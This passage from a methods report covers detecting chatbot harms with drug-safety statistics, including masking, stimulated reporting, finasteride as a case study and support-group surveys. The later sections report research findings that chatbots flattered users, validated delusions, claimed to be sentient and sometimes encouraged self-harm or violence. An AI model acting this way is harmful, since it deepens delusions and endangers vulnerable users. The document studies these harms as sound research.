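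Researchers can also check whether an analysis works by including products with known effects. *Exploration of the potential association between GLP-1 receptor agonists*, a study of suicidal behaviour among people taking diabetes and weight-loss drugs, used the antidepressant venlafaxine as a positive control, which should produce a signal. It used the drugs empagliflozin and orlistat as negative controls, which should not. For chatbots and delusions, a word processor might serve as a negative control. But researchers know of no digital product that causes delusions, so a failure to find a signal would be hard to interpret.

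### How one harm or product can hide another

A product with many reports of a harm can hide a weaker signal for another product by raising the background rate at which that harm is reported. This is called masking, or competition bias. Statins account for so many reports of rhabdomyolysis that they can hide the same harm in other drugs, as *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) acknowledges in its own analysis.

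Suppose chatbot C, also in the table, has 100 reports, eight of which concern delusions. Chatbot A supplies 40 of the 92 delusion reports in chatbot C's background. Chatbot C's PRR is 1.7, and its ROR is 1.7 with an interval of 0.8 to 3.6, so neither measure exceeds its usual threshold. If the analyst removes chatbot A from the comparison, the PRR rises to 2.6 and the ROR to 2.8, with an interval of 1.3 to 6.0. Both measures now exceed their thresholds, although chatbot C's own reports haven't changed.

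A large number of reports about one harm can also hide another harm in the same product. Suppose a campaign about dependence brings in 800 new reports on chatbot A, none of which mentions delusions. The 40 reports of delusions are still in the register, but they now make up 4% of chatbot A's 1,000 reports, down from 20% of 200. The share for the other chatbots is still 3.3%, so the PRR drops from 6.0 to 1.2 and the signal disappears.

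Drug researchers check for this by removing the common harm and repeating the analysis. The studies of GnRH agonists and of GLP-1 drugs both removed reports of stomach and bowel problems, which are so common that they could hide a link with suicidal behaviour. A chatbot analyst could do the same with dependence, removing those reports for every product, not only chatbot A. But this would lose relevant cases, since some people have both dependence and delusions. The analyst should choose the exclusions in advance and publish both results, because trying enough exclusions will eventually produce a signal.

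### Why AI incident databases cannot support the method

As of late 2026, searches of arXiv and PubMed found no disproportionality analysis of reports about chatbots or other general-purpose AI. The searches did not cover AI medical devices, whose makers report problems to device regulators.

The closest proposal is *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a group of people makes up a larger share of a system's reports than of its users. The test therefore requires a known user population. The researchers tried it on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, where it identified groups that earlier work had shown to be at a disadvantage, but they did not test it on chatbots. They excluded most existing AI incident databases, which they describe as catalogues of large, one-off accidents, whereas their method needs many individual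 reports about one system.

The existing databases hold too few relevant cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) combined three of them and collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or could have done so: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These incidents involve all kinds of AI and range from sexual exploitation and extortion to privacy leaks and physical injury. The study also includes incidents in which nobody could confirm harm, and marks them as plausible worst cases. The numbers for adults with delusions would probably be much smaller. Even for chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found only 77 matching US entries in the OECD data for 2025, and these included lawsuits and composite narratives.

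Some entries would also go into the wrong cells. Mengesha and colleagues found composite entries in the AI Incident Database, one of which was a warning by the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI. A program that tallied entries by product would count the warning as one more harmed user of Character.AI.

The reports also cover too few products. ChatGPT dominated the news articles that Chung and colleagues analysed, followed by Character.AI. With a similar mix of reports, any smaller chatbot would be compared mostly with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT would be compared largely with Character.AI. The Character.AI articles all concerned minors, so a difference between the two products might reflect the ages of their users or what journalists consider newsworthy about teenagers.

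The biggest gap in chatbot incident databases is the lack of routine reports. A drug database contains many reports of headaches, rashes and nausea, which show how often people report a harm when nothing unusual is happening. Incident databases mostly collect events that somebody considered alarming. Suppose a catalogue has 50 cases involving chatbot A, comprising 30 suicides and 20 people with delusions, and ten cases involving other chatbots, comprising nine suicides and one person with delusions. The PRR for delusions is 4.0, but the background rate depends on that one person. If one of the nine suicides had been a case of delusions instead, the PRR would be 2.0. Even with larger numbers, the PRR would only show whether delusions make up a larger share of the cases that journalists and lawyers find among chatbot A's users than among other chatbots' users.

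### How large and how mixed a database would have to be

The European Medicines Agency advises organisations to test a signal-detection system on the database where they will use it, and its guidance names no minimum size. A rough minimum follows from the formula for the ROR's standard error. To have an 80% chance that the 95% interval lies above 1, the logarithm of the true ROR must be about 2.8 standard errors above zero (1.96 for the interval and 0.84 for the 80%). The number of reports needed is then about

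N = (2.8 / ln ROR)² × (1/p_a + 1/p_b + 1/p_c + 1/p_d)

where p_a to p_d are the shares of all reports expected in each of the four cells. The table applies this to a chatbot whose delusion share is two or six times that of the other products. The inputs are invented, and the results are rounded.

| Delusions among other products' reports | Chatbot's share of all reports | Reports needed if the PRR is 2 | Reports needed if the PRR is 6 |
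|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 10% | 2,900 | 200 |
| 1 in 30 | 1% | 24,000 | 1,300 |
| 1 in 300 | 10% | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 300 | 1% | 250,000 | 13,000 |

The lower rows are more realistic, because delusions would be rare in a register with plenty of routine reports. In every row, the register needs about 16 to 20 delusion reports on the chatbot to detect a doubling, and the total depends on how many other reports it must collect to get them. The figures in the last column are too optimistic, since they correspond to only three or four delusion reports. With so few, the formula is unreliable and the count would often fall below the three-report minimum.

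These totals are for a single comparison and count only the usable reports left after removing duplicates and composite stories. If an analyst split a chatbot's reports equally among five versions, each version would need nearly as many reports as the whole chatbot did, so the register would have to be almost five times as large. To detect a doubling, a register would therefore need tens of thousands of reports for a leading chatbot and hundreds of thousands for a minor one. A few thousand might be enough to detect a very strong link.

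The mix of reports in the register matters as much as their number. No single product should supply most of the background reports, and the register should cover companion apps, general assistants and some products other than chatbots. Most reports should describe ordinary harms, such as eye strain, a lost night's sleep, distress at a rude reply or minor injury from bad advice. Billing complaints and technical faults would increase the total without making the background more useful, because their number depends on each company's prices and software. All reporters would have to use the same form, whatever the harm.

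Volunteers who collect news stories could not assemble such a register. Company help desks probably already receive many of the necessary reports, but each company sees mainly complaints about its own products. Several companies would have to send their routine reports to a shared register, using the same definitions, before anyone could calculate a meaningful ROR for any one company's products.

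## Separating real signals from reports prompted by publicity

Even a large, well-mixed register depends on people deciding to send reports, and a news story can quickly change whether they do. Stimulated reporting is reporting prompted by publicity, warnings or lawsuits. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* distinguishes some related patterns. Notoriety bias is a rise in reports of a particular harm once people have heard of it. The spillover effect occurs when the attention spreads to similar drugs. In the Weber effect, reports rise soon after a drug goes on sale, then decline.

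Chatbots could show all of these patterns. Someone who reads about ChatGPT and psychosis may decide to report a relative's experience with Character.AI. Each new model could also restart the Weber pattern and draw more reports than its predecessor, even if the two are equally harmful. Yuan and colleagues note that people may report striking events, such as suicidality, more readily than less noticeable ones, so psychiatric harms may be especially prone to notoriety bias.

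### When publicity changes the reporting odds ratio

In the invented register from the previous section, chatbot A has a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 7.25 for delusions. Suppose publicity triples some of the report counts while the number of people harmed stays the same.

| Reports that triple | Chatbot A: delusions, other harms | Other chatbots: delusions, other harms | ROR | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
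| None | 40, 160 | 60, 1,740 | 7.25 | 6.0 |
| Delusions, every chatbot | 120, 160 | 180, 1,740 | 7.25 | 4.6 |
| All harms, chatbot A only | 120, 480 | 60, 1,740 | 7.25 | 6.0 |
| Delusions, chatbot A only | 120, 160 | 60, 1,740 | 21.75 | 12.9 |
| Delusions, other chatbots only | 40, 160 | 180, 1,740 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The ROR stays at 7.25 if publicity triples delusion reports for every chatbot, because the odds triple on both sides of the comparison. It also stays the same if publicity triples all of chatbot A's reports, because delusions remain a fifth of them. It changes only when publicity affects one combination of product and harm more than the others.

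In general, suppose publicity multiplies all reports on chatbot A by p, all delusion reports by h, and delusion reports on chatbot A by a further factor s. The four counts become phs·a, p·b, h·c and d, so

ROR = (phs·a × d) / (p·b × h·c) = s × (ad / bc)

The factors p and h cancel in the reporting odds ratio (ROR), leaving only s. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) lacks this protection and falls from 6.0 to 4.6 when delusion reports triple for every chatbot.

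Headlines tend to name a product and a harm together, as in "ChatGPT psychosis". The extra reports they prompt also make the distorted result look more precise. When only chatbot A's delusion reports triple, the 95% interval runs from 15.3 to 30.9, which is narrower relative to the ROR than the original interval of 4.7 to 11.2. Publicity about a rival can instead hide a signal, as in the last row of the table.

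The formula also shows how strong publicity would have to be to explain a signal by itself. If chatbot A were no different from the others, publicity would have to multiply its delusion reports by 7.25, on top of any general effect on chatbot A or on delusions. An analyst can ask whether any known campaign has had an effect that large.

### How much official warnings stimulate reports

Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated reporting*, tested whether FDA safety alerts affect reporting to FAERS, the agency's database of adverse event reports. They compared real alerts with sham ones, which show how often reporting rises without a real alert. Among 100 drugs, reporting rose by at least 1% in the short term after 21 real alerts and 25 sham ones. In a longer-term analysis of 91 drugs, it rose after 24 real alerts and 28 sham ones. They concluded that FDA alerts do not significantly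 affect most reporting.

In their supplement, Hoffman and colleagues list some exceptions, which were drugs with large increases in reports of the specific harm named in an alert. Most of these harms concerned the heart or blood vessels, but the list also includes suicidality and anger or hostility. An analyst therefore cannot assume that publicity explains every rise in reports, or that it had no effect on a particular psychiatric signal. Months of news stories and lawsuits may also affect reporting more than an official alert does.

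Researchers could measure that effect directly. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse* (2020) grouped 412,901 FAERS reports on 28 groups of drugs by week and month, then tested whether reporting varied with the volume of lawyers' advertising, Google searches, media coverage and FDA safety actions. Researchers could run a similar test on a chatbot register using the date of each report and a count of news stories.

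### Finasteride and suicidality

The drug finasteride shows how hard it can be to separate a real effect from the effect of publicity. Men take 1 mg tablets for hair loss and 5 mg tablets for an enlarged prostate, and the hair-loss group is much younger. Publicity about psychiatric harm rose sharply in 2012. Gupta, Bamimore and colleagues (2025), in *Finasteride Use*, list three events around that time: the FDA changed the drug's label, an article on lasting sexual problems and depressive symptoms received wide media coverage, and campaigners set up the Post-Finasteride Syndrome Foundation.

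#### The VigiBase study

Nguyen and colleagues (2021) searched VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions, for reports received up to 2019. They found 356 reports of suicidality (suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths) among finasteride users, and 2,926 of depression or anxiety. EMA's *Assessment report* (2025), from the European Medicines Agency, summarises their results:

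| Reports analysed | ROR for suicidality (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All finasteride reports | 1.63 (1.47 to 1.81) |
| Younger patients, up to about age 45 | 3.47 (2.90 to 4.15) |
| Patients treated for hair loss | 2.06 (1.81 to 2.34) |
| Older patients, or those with an enlarged prostate | No signal |
| After 2012 | 2.13 (1.91 to 2.39) |

The ROR for depression and anxiety was higher, at 4.33. About four fifths of both kinds of report dated from 2015 to 2019.

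The researchers also examined three other drugs and found no signal for any of them. Minoxidil treats hair loss in a different way, so it should have shown a signal if distress about hair loss explained the one for finasteride. Tamsulosin provided a similar check for men with an enlarged prostate. Dutasteride works in much the same way as finasteride, so it should have shown a signal if the shared mechanism was responsible.

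If publicity about finasteride had prompted the reports, we would expect this pattern. But men take dutasteride mainly for prostate problems, so its users are older, and finasteride showed no signal in older men. The comparison therefore cannot rule out an effect confined to younger men. Nguyen and colleagues accepted both stimulated reporting and greater vulnerability in younger patients as possible explanations. Co-author Trinh, quoted by Brigham and Women's, advised doctors to consider the risk when prescribing finasteride to younger men. In Dermatology Times' *Study examines finasteride risks for younger males*, Ho, who had written a commentary on the results, warned that stimulated reporting was a reason not to treat them as proof of cause.

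#### Before and after 2012

Gupta and colleagues compared three periods in FAERS and left out 2012 itself. Their RORs for suicidal thoughts were:

| Drug | 2006–2011 | 2013–2018 | 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finasteride, any dose | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.5) | 2.8 (2.5 to 3.1) | 5.0 (4.5 to 5.5) |
| Finasteride, 1 mg | 1.8 (1.0 to 3.2) | 3.6 (3.0 to 4.3) | 9.9 (8.0 to 12.2) |
| Finasteride, 5 mg | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.7) | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.3) | 2.4 (1.7 to 3.3) |
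| Dutasteride | 0.4 (0.1 to 2.6) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) | 0.6 (0.3 to 1.0) |

The change after 2012 and the lack of any signal for dutasteride both fit stimulated reporting. But the figures from before 2012 are weak evidence that finasteride was harmless. The interval for the 1 mg tablet ran from 0.98 to 3.22, so the data were compatible with anything from no association to a threefold one.

The ROR also kept rising long after 2012. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed. But a general increase in reports of suicidal thoughts would largely cancel out of the ROR, so the pandemic could explain the rise only if it affected reports on finasteride more than those on other drugs. The rise could also be due to continued publicity, or to a real effect that patients and doctors had learned to recognise.

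#### The European regulator's conclusion

In September 2024, the French medicines agency asked for a European review. EMA's safety committee examined 739 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour among people taking finasteride or dutasteride. Assessors used the WHO-UMC categories to rate a causal link to the drug as "probable" in 16 cases and "possible" in 309. They could not assess 346, mostly because the reports lacked information. In 13 of the 16 probable cases, the symptoms improved when the patient stopped the drug, but there were no cases of rechallenge, in which a patient restarts the drug.

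Fourteen of the 16 probable cases involved the 1 mg tablet, although total use of the 5 mg tablet was about three times as high. If the risk rose with the dose, one would expect more cases with the 5 mg tablet. EMA found no explanation in the literature. The difference could reflect the patients' ages, the distress of losing hair or the publicity, which focused on men taking the drug for hair loss.

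The committee also reviewed clinical trials and studies of medical records. No suicide-related events occurred on finasteride in the trials. The studies of medical records do not depend on anyone deciding to report a suspected reaction. A Canadian study of 93,197 men aged 66 or over who started finasteride or dutasteride found no increase in suicide, but in the first 18 months their rates of self-harm and newly diagnosed depression were nearly double those of men not taking the drugs. A Swedish study of more than two million men aged 50 to 90 found 61% more depression among finasteride users and 68% more among dutasteride users.

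These results complicate the comparison with dutasteride. If both drugs are similarly associated with depression, the reports may lack a dutasteride signal because people rarely suspected that drug, not because it had no effect. The records have their own biases. They mostly cover older men, and men with troublesome prostate symptoms may be more depressed regardless of which drug they take.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) confirmed suicidal thoughts as a side effect of both strengths of finasteride tablet (*Measures to minimise risk of suicidal thoughts with finasteride and dutasteride medicines*, 2025). It could not estimate how often they occur, and it judged that the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. The measures include a patient card in packs of the 1 mg tablet. The agency found too little evidence to establish a link with dutasteride but added a precautionary warning to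 its product information. The European Commission made the decision binding in August 2025.

#### The continuing dispute

In *Failing Public Health Again?*, Brezis (2025) argues that the publicity uncovered a real effect that manufacturers and regulators should have found years earlier. He had served as an expert witness in a trial over the suicide of a finasteride user. His strongest evidence predates the publicity. In 2002, doctors described 19 patients who became depressed while taking finasteride and recovered after stopping. Two agreed to take it again, and both relapsed.

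Some of his other arguments are weaker. He calculates that if finasteride had no effect, there would be only a 0.4% chance that all eight studies in his table would point towards harm. That treats the studies as independent coin tosses, but several used overlapping databases and were exposed to the same publicity. He also cites *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) as evidence that reporting is not usually artificially stimulated. That study of 62 newly approved drugs examined the effect of a drug's age on reporting, not the effect of publicity about a known harm.

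Brezis also points out that the FDA had received only 18 reports of suicide among finasteride users by 2011, although at ordinary suicide rates thousands of users would have killed themselves. This suggests few suicides among users were reported, but it cannot show how many the drug caused.

Tringali and Tringali (2025) object in their reply, *Reframing the Discussion on Finasteride and Neuropsychiatric Safety*, that media attention can inflate reports and that hair loss itself causes distress. They emphasise that the Canadian study found no increase in suicide. That result is reassuring about older men, but it does not settle the question for younger men taking finasteride for hair loss.

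*Suicidality incidence rates in adult male patients* (Amini, Verhamme and van Leeuwen, 2026), a later European study, used seven databases from six countries to measure the combined rate of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, attempts and deaths. In a British database, the rate was 2.08 per 1,000 person-years (95% interval 0.76 to 4.54) among men with newly diagnosed hair loss, compared with 1.47 among men in general. Most groups treated for hair loss were so small that they had no recorded events. Public records would also miss many users in Britain, where the 1 mg tablet is available only by private prescription.

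In May 2026, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced stronger warnings in *Finasteride and Dutasteride*. It had received 170 Yellow Card reports of suicidal thoughts and related events for finasteride and five for dutasteride. The dispute continues, and the evidence is still most limited for young men, who account for most of the reports.

A drug can cause a harm even if publicity also prompts reports of it. Suppose finasteride's reporting odds ratio (ROR) would be 2 without publicity, and publicity multiplied the relevant reports by 2.5 (invented figures). The observed ROR would be 5, about the same as in 2019–2023. An ROR of 1 without publicity and a publicity factor of 5 would give the same result. Evidence that publicity increased reporting does not show which case is closer to the truth.

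### Five checks, in order

An analyst can split the reports into those made before and after the publicity. The analyst should choose the dividing date before looking at the results and, like Gupta and colleagues, leave out the period when the publicity was starting. If the signal was present before the publicity, publicity cannot fully explain it. If it was absent, the confidence interval for the earlier period shows whether there were enough reports to detect it. This comparison is difficult for chatbots because hardly anyone was collecting reports before the first prominent stories.

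Comparing onset dates with report dates can help distinguish a backlog of old cases from a flow of new ones. In a hypothetical example, a news story appears on 1 June and 60 reports arrive over the next two months, 45 about illnesses that began before June and 15 about later ones. The story may have prompted all 60 reports, but it can't have given the 45 people the idea of "AI psychosis" before they fell ill. If publicity mainly released a backlog, reports with early onset dates should dwindle as the backlog clears. Continuing reports of recent onsets would be more worrying, although continuing publicity could also produce them.

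Onset dates are often approximate. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* warns of faulty memory and rounding in drug reports, where six days and eight days may both become "one week". Someone who has read about a product change may also date the start of an illness close to that change.

To check whether publicity explains the reports about a product, the best comparison is a product with similar users but less publicity. If people report the same harm from the second product, publicity is a less likely explanation, unless attention has spread from the first product to the second. A lack of reports is harder to interpret, as with dutasteride, because people may not suspect the less famous product.

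Analysts can track harms that received no publicity, including some that the suspected mechanism would also cause and some unrelated to it. For example, if a flattering chatbot encourages mania, reckless spending might also increase. Eye strain would be an unrelated harm. If reports of every harm rise together, the product may have more users or be getting more attention.

Recent finasteride data show why the other harms matter. Thaibah, Banji and colleagues (2025), in *Suicidality Risks Associated with Finasteride, a 5-Alpha Reductase Inhibitor*, counted 171 reports of suicidality in FAERS for 2019 and 363 for 2024, yet the ROR fell from 27.5 to 19.0. Their ROR and PRR together imply that suicidality fell from about 21% of finasteride reports to about 14%, so the total number of finasteride reports must have roughly tripled. An analyst who counted only the suicidality reports would have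 seen them double and missed the faster rise in other complaints. These RORs are several times those of Gupta and colleagues, who used the same database but analysed each type of suicidal event separately, so comparing periods across studies would be misleading.

Analysts can look for the effects of publicity by calculating the reporting odds ratio (ROR) separately for each type of reporter. Consumers sent 62% of the suicidality reports that Thaibah and colleagues analysed, physicians 19% and lawyers 1.5%. A signal that appeared only in lawyers' reports after a lawsuit would suggest stimulated reporting, while one that appeared in every group would be more convincing. Agreement between groups is not conclusive, because news coverage can also prompt doctors to report. The reporter's country can matter too. Although FAERS is an American database, 39% of these reports came from Britain.

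### What happened in mid-2025?

The same checks apply to the cluster of chatbot harms in 2025. The support-group reports used in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* include 86 dated onsets, concentrated between April and September, when several events happened close together.

In late April, OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then began to withdraw it within days. The same month, it gave ChatGPT a memory that could draw on earlier conversations. The first prominent press stories followed in May and June, and the support group opened its survey on 7 August. The number of people using chatbots was also growing. Each explanation makes different predictions:

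| Explanation | When illnesses should begin | Where the rise should appear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | A sharp rise in late April and early May, then a fall | People who used the updated GPT-4o |
| Memory | A rise from April that continues after OpenAI withdrew the update | ChatGPT users with memory switched on |
| Press coverage | No real change, but more reports from May onwards | The products and harms in the stories |
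| Growing use | A gradual rise over many months | Every chatbot with a growing number of users |
| Timing of the survey | No real change, but recent illnesses dominate the reports | All products and harms in the survey |

The update alone is a poor explanation for the whole cluster because it lasted only days, while the onsets span two quarters. It could still have started some delusions that relatives noticed weeks later. A broader explanation is that GPT-4o was too agreeable even without the update. If so, onsets should have fallen as people switched to less agreeable models, and users who stayed with GPT-4o should have kept falling ill at a higher rate than those who switched.

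The chatbot's memory feature fits the duration better, since it could carry a false belief from one conversation into the next. If memory contributed to the harms, chat logs should show the chatbot bringing up old delusional themes unprompted, and harms should be less common among similar users who had switched memory off. The survey did not ask whether users had switched it off.

Press coverage and the timing of the survey could together produce the cluster even if the true rate of illness had not changed. People who read the stories in May and June and found the survey in August might be most likely to report problems from the past few months. Those with older problems might have forgotten when they began, or have recovered and lost interest. If the timing of the survey explains the cluster, a similar survey opened a year later should find a peak in 2026.

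The five checks do little to separate these explanations with the data available:

- **Publicity date:** Every report arrived after the first prominent stories, so there is no earlier set for comparison.
- **Onset date:** Dates given only by month cannot separate the memory feature from the update, since both arrived in April.
- **Similar products:** ChatGPT appears in 126 of the 185 reports, leaving at most 59 about other products alone. If these have onset dates as often as the rest, only about 27 do.
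- **Unpublicised harms:** The survey invited people to report harm to mental health, so it has no routine complaints such as eye strain.
- **Reporter type:** Affected people supplied 33 of the onset dates, and relatives and other observers supplied 53. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* combines them in one chart. Separate charts could show whether the cluster appears in both groups, but each would have few cases.

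The median length of chatbot use, where reported, was 12 months. This could reflect a gradual effect of long use or a product change that affected established users.

OpenAI's records could provide a much better test, because they should show which accounts received the update or the memory feature, and on which day. If some users received either one earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their health, researchers could check whether harms also began earlier in that group. News coverage would have reached both groups at about the same time, so it could not easily explain any difference in timing.

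## Using reports from support groups

The survey behind the mid-2025 cluster came from the Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit that supports people who say a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, its founder, Etienne Brisson, began collecting stories in March 2025, while his uncle was in hospital. The uncle had become convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that Brisson searched Reddit for similar experiences and messaged about 25 people in the first week. About ten replied, describing six deaths or hospitalisations. Brisson had looked for cases like his uncle's, so six out of ten is weak evidence of how such episodes usually end.

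By March 2026 the group had around 200 members, some of whom had found it through the press. One man still believed he was rescuing a conscious ChatGPT when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a member of the group, recognised his own story and got in touch. The group's moderators introduce willing members to journalists and researchers, and the group also connects people with lawyers, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. The group's survey may therefore include people who also appear in news stories and lawsuits.

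### What the 185 reports describe

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* analysed responses that the group's web form received between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. The group removed identifying details and passed the responses to King's College London. The form received 137 first-hand responses and 100 second-hand ones from relatives, partners and friends. The researchers excluded non-responses, duplicates and accounts with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports. They excluded 31% of the first-hand responses but only 10% of the second-hand ones. If people who were still unwell wrote the least, the first-hand reports may under-represent them.

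Two raters with clinical experience read each report and marked every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements, and the published counts include only features marked "present".

The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55%). Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 involved persecutory beliefs, and 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Across all the reports, 105 described isolation, 61 the breakdown of a relationship, 39 a hospital admission and 31 the loss of a job. Four second-hand reports described a suicide. Only eight reports mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms, so most gave no clear outcome. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records.

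Before the third rater stepped in, the first two agreed about delusions in 71% of reports (kappa 0.52). They disagreed about roughly 54 people, often perhaps because a short account did not say how firmly the person held a belief. Agreement was better on concrete matters such as sleep loss (kappa 0.80) and complete on deaths by suicide, but poor on whether the episode was the person's first mental illness (kappa 0.35). The raters eventually classified 83 reports as first illnesses, a number that needs particular caution because a chatbot that makes healthy people ill would be a different problem from one that worsens existing illness.

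### Why relatives and affected people gave different accounts

The two groups of reports differ widely on some features and hardly at all on others:

| Feature | First-hand reports (95) | Second-hand reports (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| First mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Belief in AI consciousness | 17% | 46% |
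| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Hospital admission | 20% | 22% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* suggests that the affected people may have poor insight and that relatives may report more severe and conspicuous cases. The hospital figures are some evidence against the second suggestion. Admissions were about equally common in cases reported by relatives and cases reported by the affected people themselves, and each group had eight involuntary admissions.

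First-hand and second-hand reporters also see different things. A wife can notice that her husband has stopped seeing friends without having read his conversations with the chatbot. This could explain why isolation is more common in the second-hand reports, while encouragement of harm appears almost entirely in the first-hand ones.

The two sets of reports also describe different people. The median age was 30 in the first-hand reports and 38 in the second-hand ones, and 12 of the 13 people under 18 reported for themselves. To find out how much of the difference between the sets depends on who is reporting, researchers would need accounts of the same episode from both the affected person and a relative.

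The difference in first illnesses may simply be because the relatives' form did not ask about previous diagnoses. Only 9% of second-hand reports mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of first-hand reports. A relative who left out an old diagnosis could make a relapse look like a first illness. The combined figure of 32% for previous mental illness is therefore probably too low.

### How the form may have shaped the answers

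The relatives' form included the question "Did they express that the AI was conscious, alive, or a real person?" Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme, and 41 of the 57 reports with this theme were second-hand. A relative might answer "yes" because a man once said his chatbot felt alive, and a rater could then record a belief the man never seriously held.

Religious themes provide a rough check, because the relatives' form did not ask about them. They appeared in about 10% of both first-hand and second-hand reports, as one would expect if the question about AI consciousness had inflated the count for that theme. But the form did not ask about grandiose beliefs either, and these appeared in 46% of second-hand reports and only 20% of first-hand ones, so the two groups can differ even on themes the form did not ask about. AI consciousness was also the most common theme in the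 first-hand reports, so the question probably did not create the theme, though it may have exaggerated its frequency.

Relatives could tick boxes for ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, but had to type the name of any other product. ChatGPT appeared in 71 of the 90 second-hand reports, Google's Gemini in five and Anthropic's Claude in two. Someone who had ticked ChatGPT may not have bothered to type a second name. Even so, a box did not guarantee reports, since no second-hand report named Replika. (Whether ChatGPT's share of reports exceeds its share of use is a separate question.)

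The form relatives filled in also included the question "What is your gender?" The study recorded 55 males and 25 females, 74 of them from second-hand reports. If relatives answered the question literally, they gave their own gender, so the male majority partly reflects who filled in the form.

The relatives' form had no question about sleep, drug use or hours spent with the chatbot. Sleep loss appeared in 16% of all reports, which probably understates how common it was. Only five second-hand reports included how long the person had been using a chatbot, so the median duration of 12 months comes almost entirely from first-hand reports.

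### Chat logs from people who said they were harmed

Conversation logs avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on memory or on the wording of a form. From September 2025 to January 2026, researchers collected logs for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* by surveying people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. They advertised the survey on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project supplied further logs, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions and some they could not read. This left 19 users, one of whom had died by suicide, and about 390,000 messages.

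The team read samples of the logs and listed 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A language model then scored each message from 0 to 10 for each relevant behaviour, using the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but behaviours involving self-harm or violence required a 9. On a test set of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed with the majority of three human raters 78% of the time (kappa 0.57). Agreement varied greatly between behaviours, and kappa was only 0.08 for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities.

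More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, and in 21.2% it misrepresented itself as sentient. Of the users' messages, 15.5% were labeled delusional. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56% of the 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases. These figures are shares of messages, and one long log can contain many such messages, so the figures do not show how many users received such replies.

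Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, after the researchers allowed for the message's position in the conversation. The researchers acknowledge that romance may keep people talking, or that people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn to romance.

The logs are strong evidence of what these chatbots wrote to people with delusions. They can't be used to tell whether the replies were unusual, because the study had no logs from heavy users who stayed well. For example, summarising what the user had just said counted as sycophantic, but chatbots also do this in ordinary conversations about recipes or tax returns.

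### How selecting for harm can create a link

A sample made up of people who report harm can show a link between two features even if users in general show none. Suppose that 10,000 people use a chatbot, which validates far-fetched beliefs for half of them. In each half, 2% develop delusions, so validation makes no difference. People with delusions are most likely to report if the chatbot had agreed with them, because they or their relatives then have something to blame. (All the figures are invented.)

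| Group | Users | Share who report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, validation | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Delusions, no validation | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| No delusions, validation | 4,900 | 1% | 49 |
| No delusions, no validation | 4,900 | 1% | 49 |

Validation now appears in 40 of the 50 reports with delusions (80%) and 49 of the 98 others (50%). The odds of validation are four times as high in the reports with delusions, purely because of who reported.

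Selection can also make validation by a chatbot look protective. Suppose half of the people with delusions and half of everyone else had their beliefs validated. Among people with delusions, 40% report whether or not they received validation. Among everyone else, 2% of those who received validation report, perhaps because they later felt manipulated, and 1% of the rest do. Validation would then appear in 50% of the reports from people with delusions and 67% of the others.

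In the Human Line Project's data, the chatbot had validated beliefs in 50 of the 102 reports with delusions (49%) and in nine of the other 83 (11%). Validation may contribute to delusions, but selection could produce the same pattern. The coding could too, because a rater can hardly record that a chatbot validated a belief unless the report describes one.

Apparent risk factors have the same weakness. More than half of the people who reported their own experiences had a psychiatric diagnosis. A diagnosis might make users more vulnerable, or it might make them more likely to join a support group and describe their experience in terms of mental health. The 55% figure for delusions also doesn't measure how often users become delusional, since nobody knows how many users the 185 people represent.

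### Turning harmful conversations into tests

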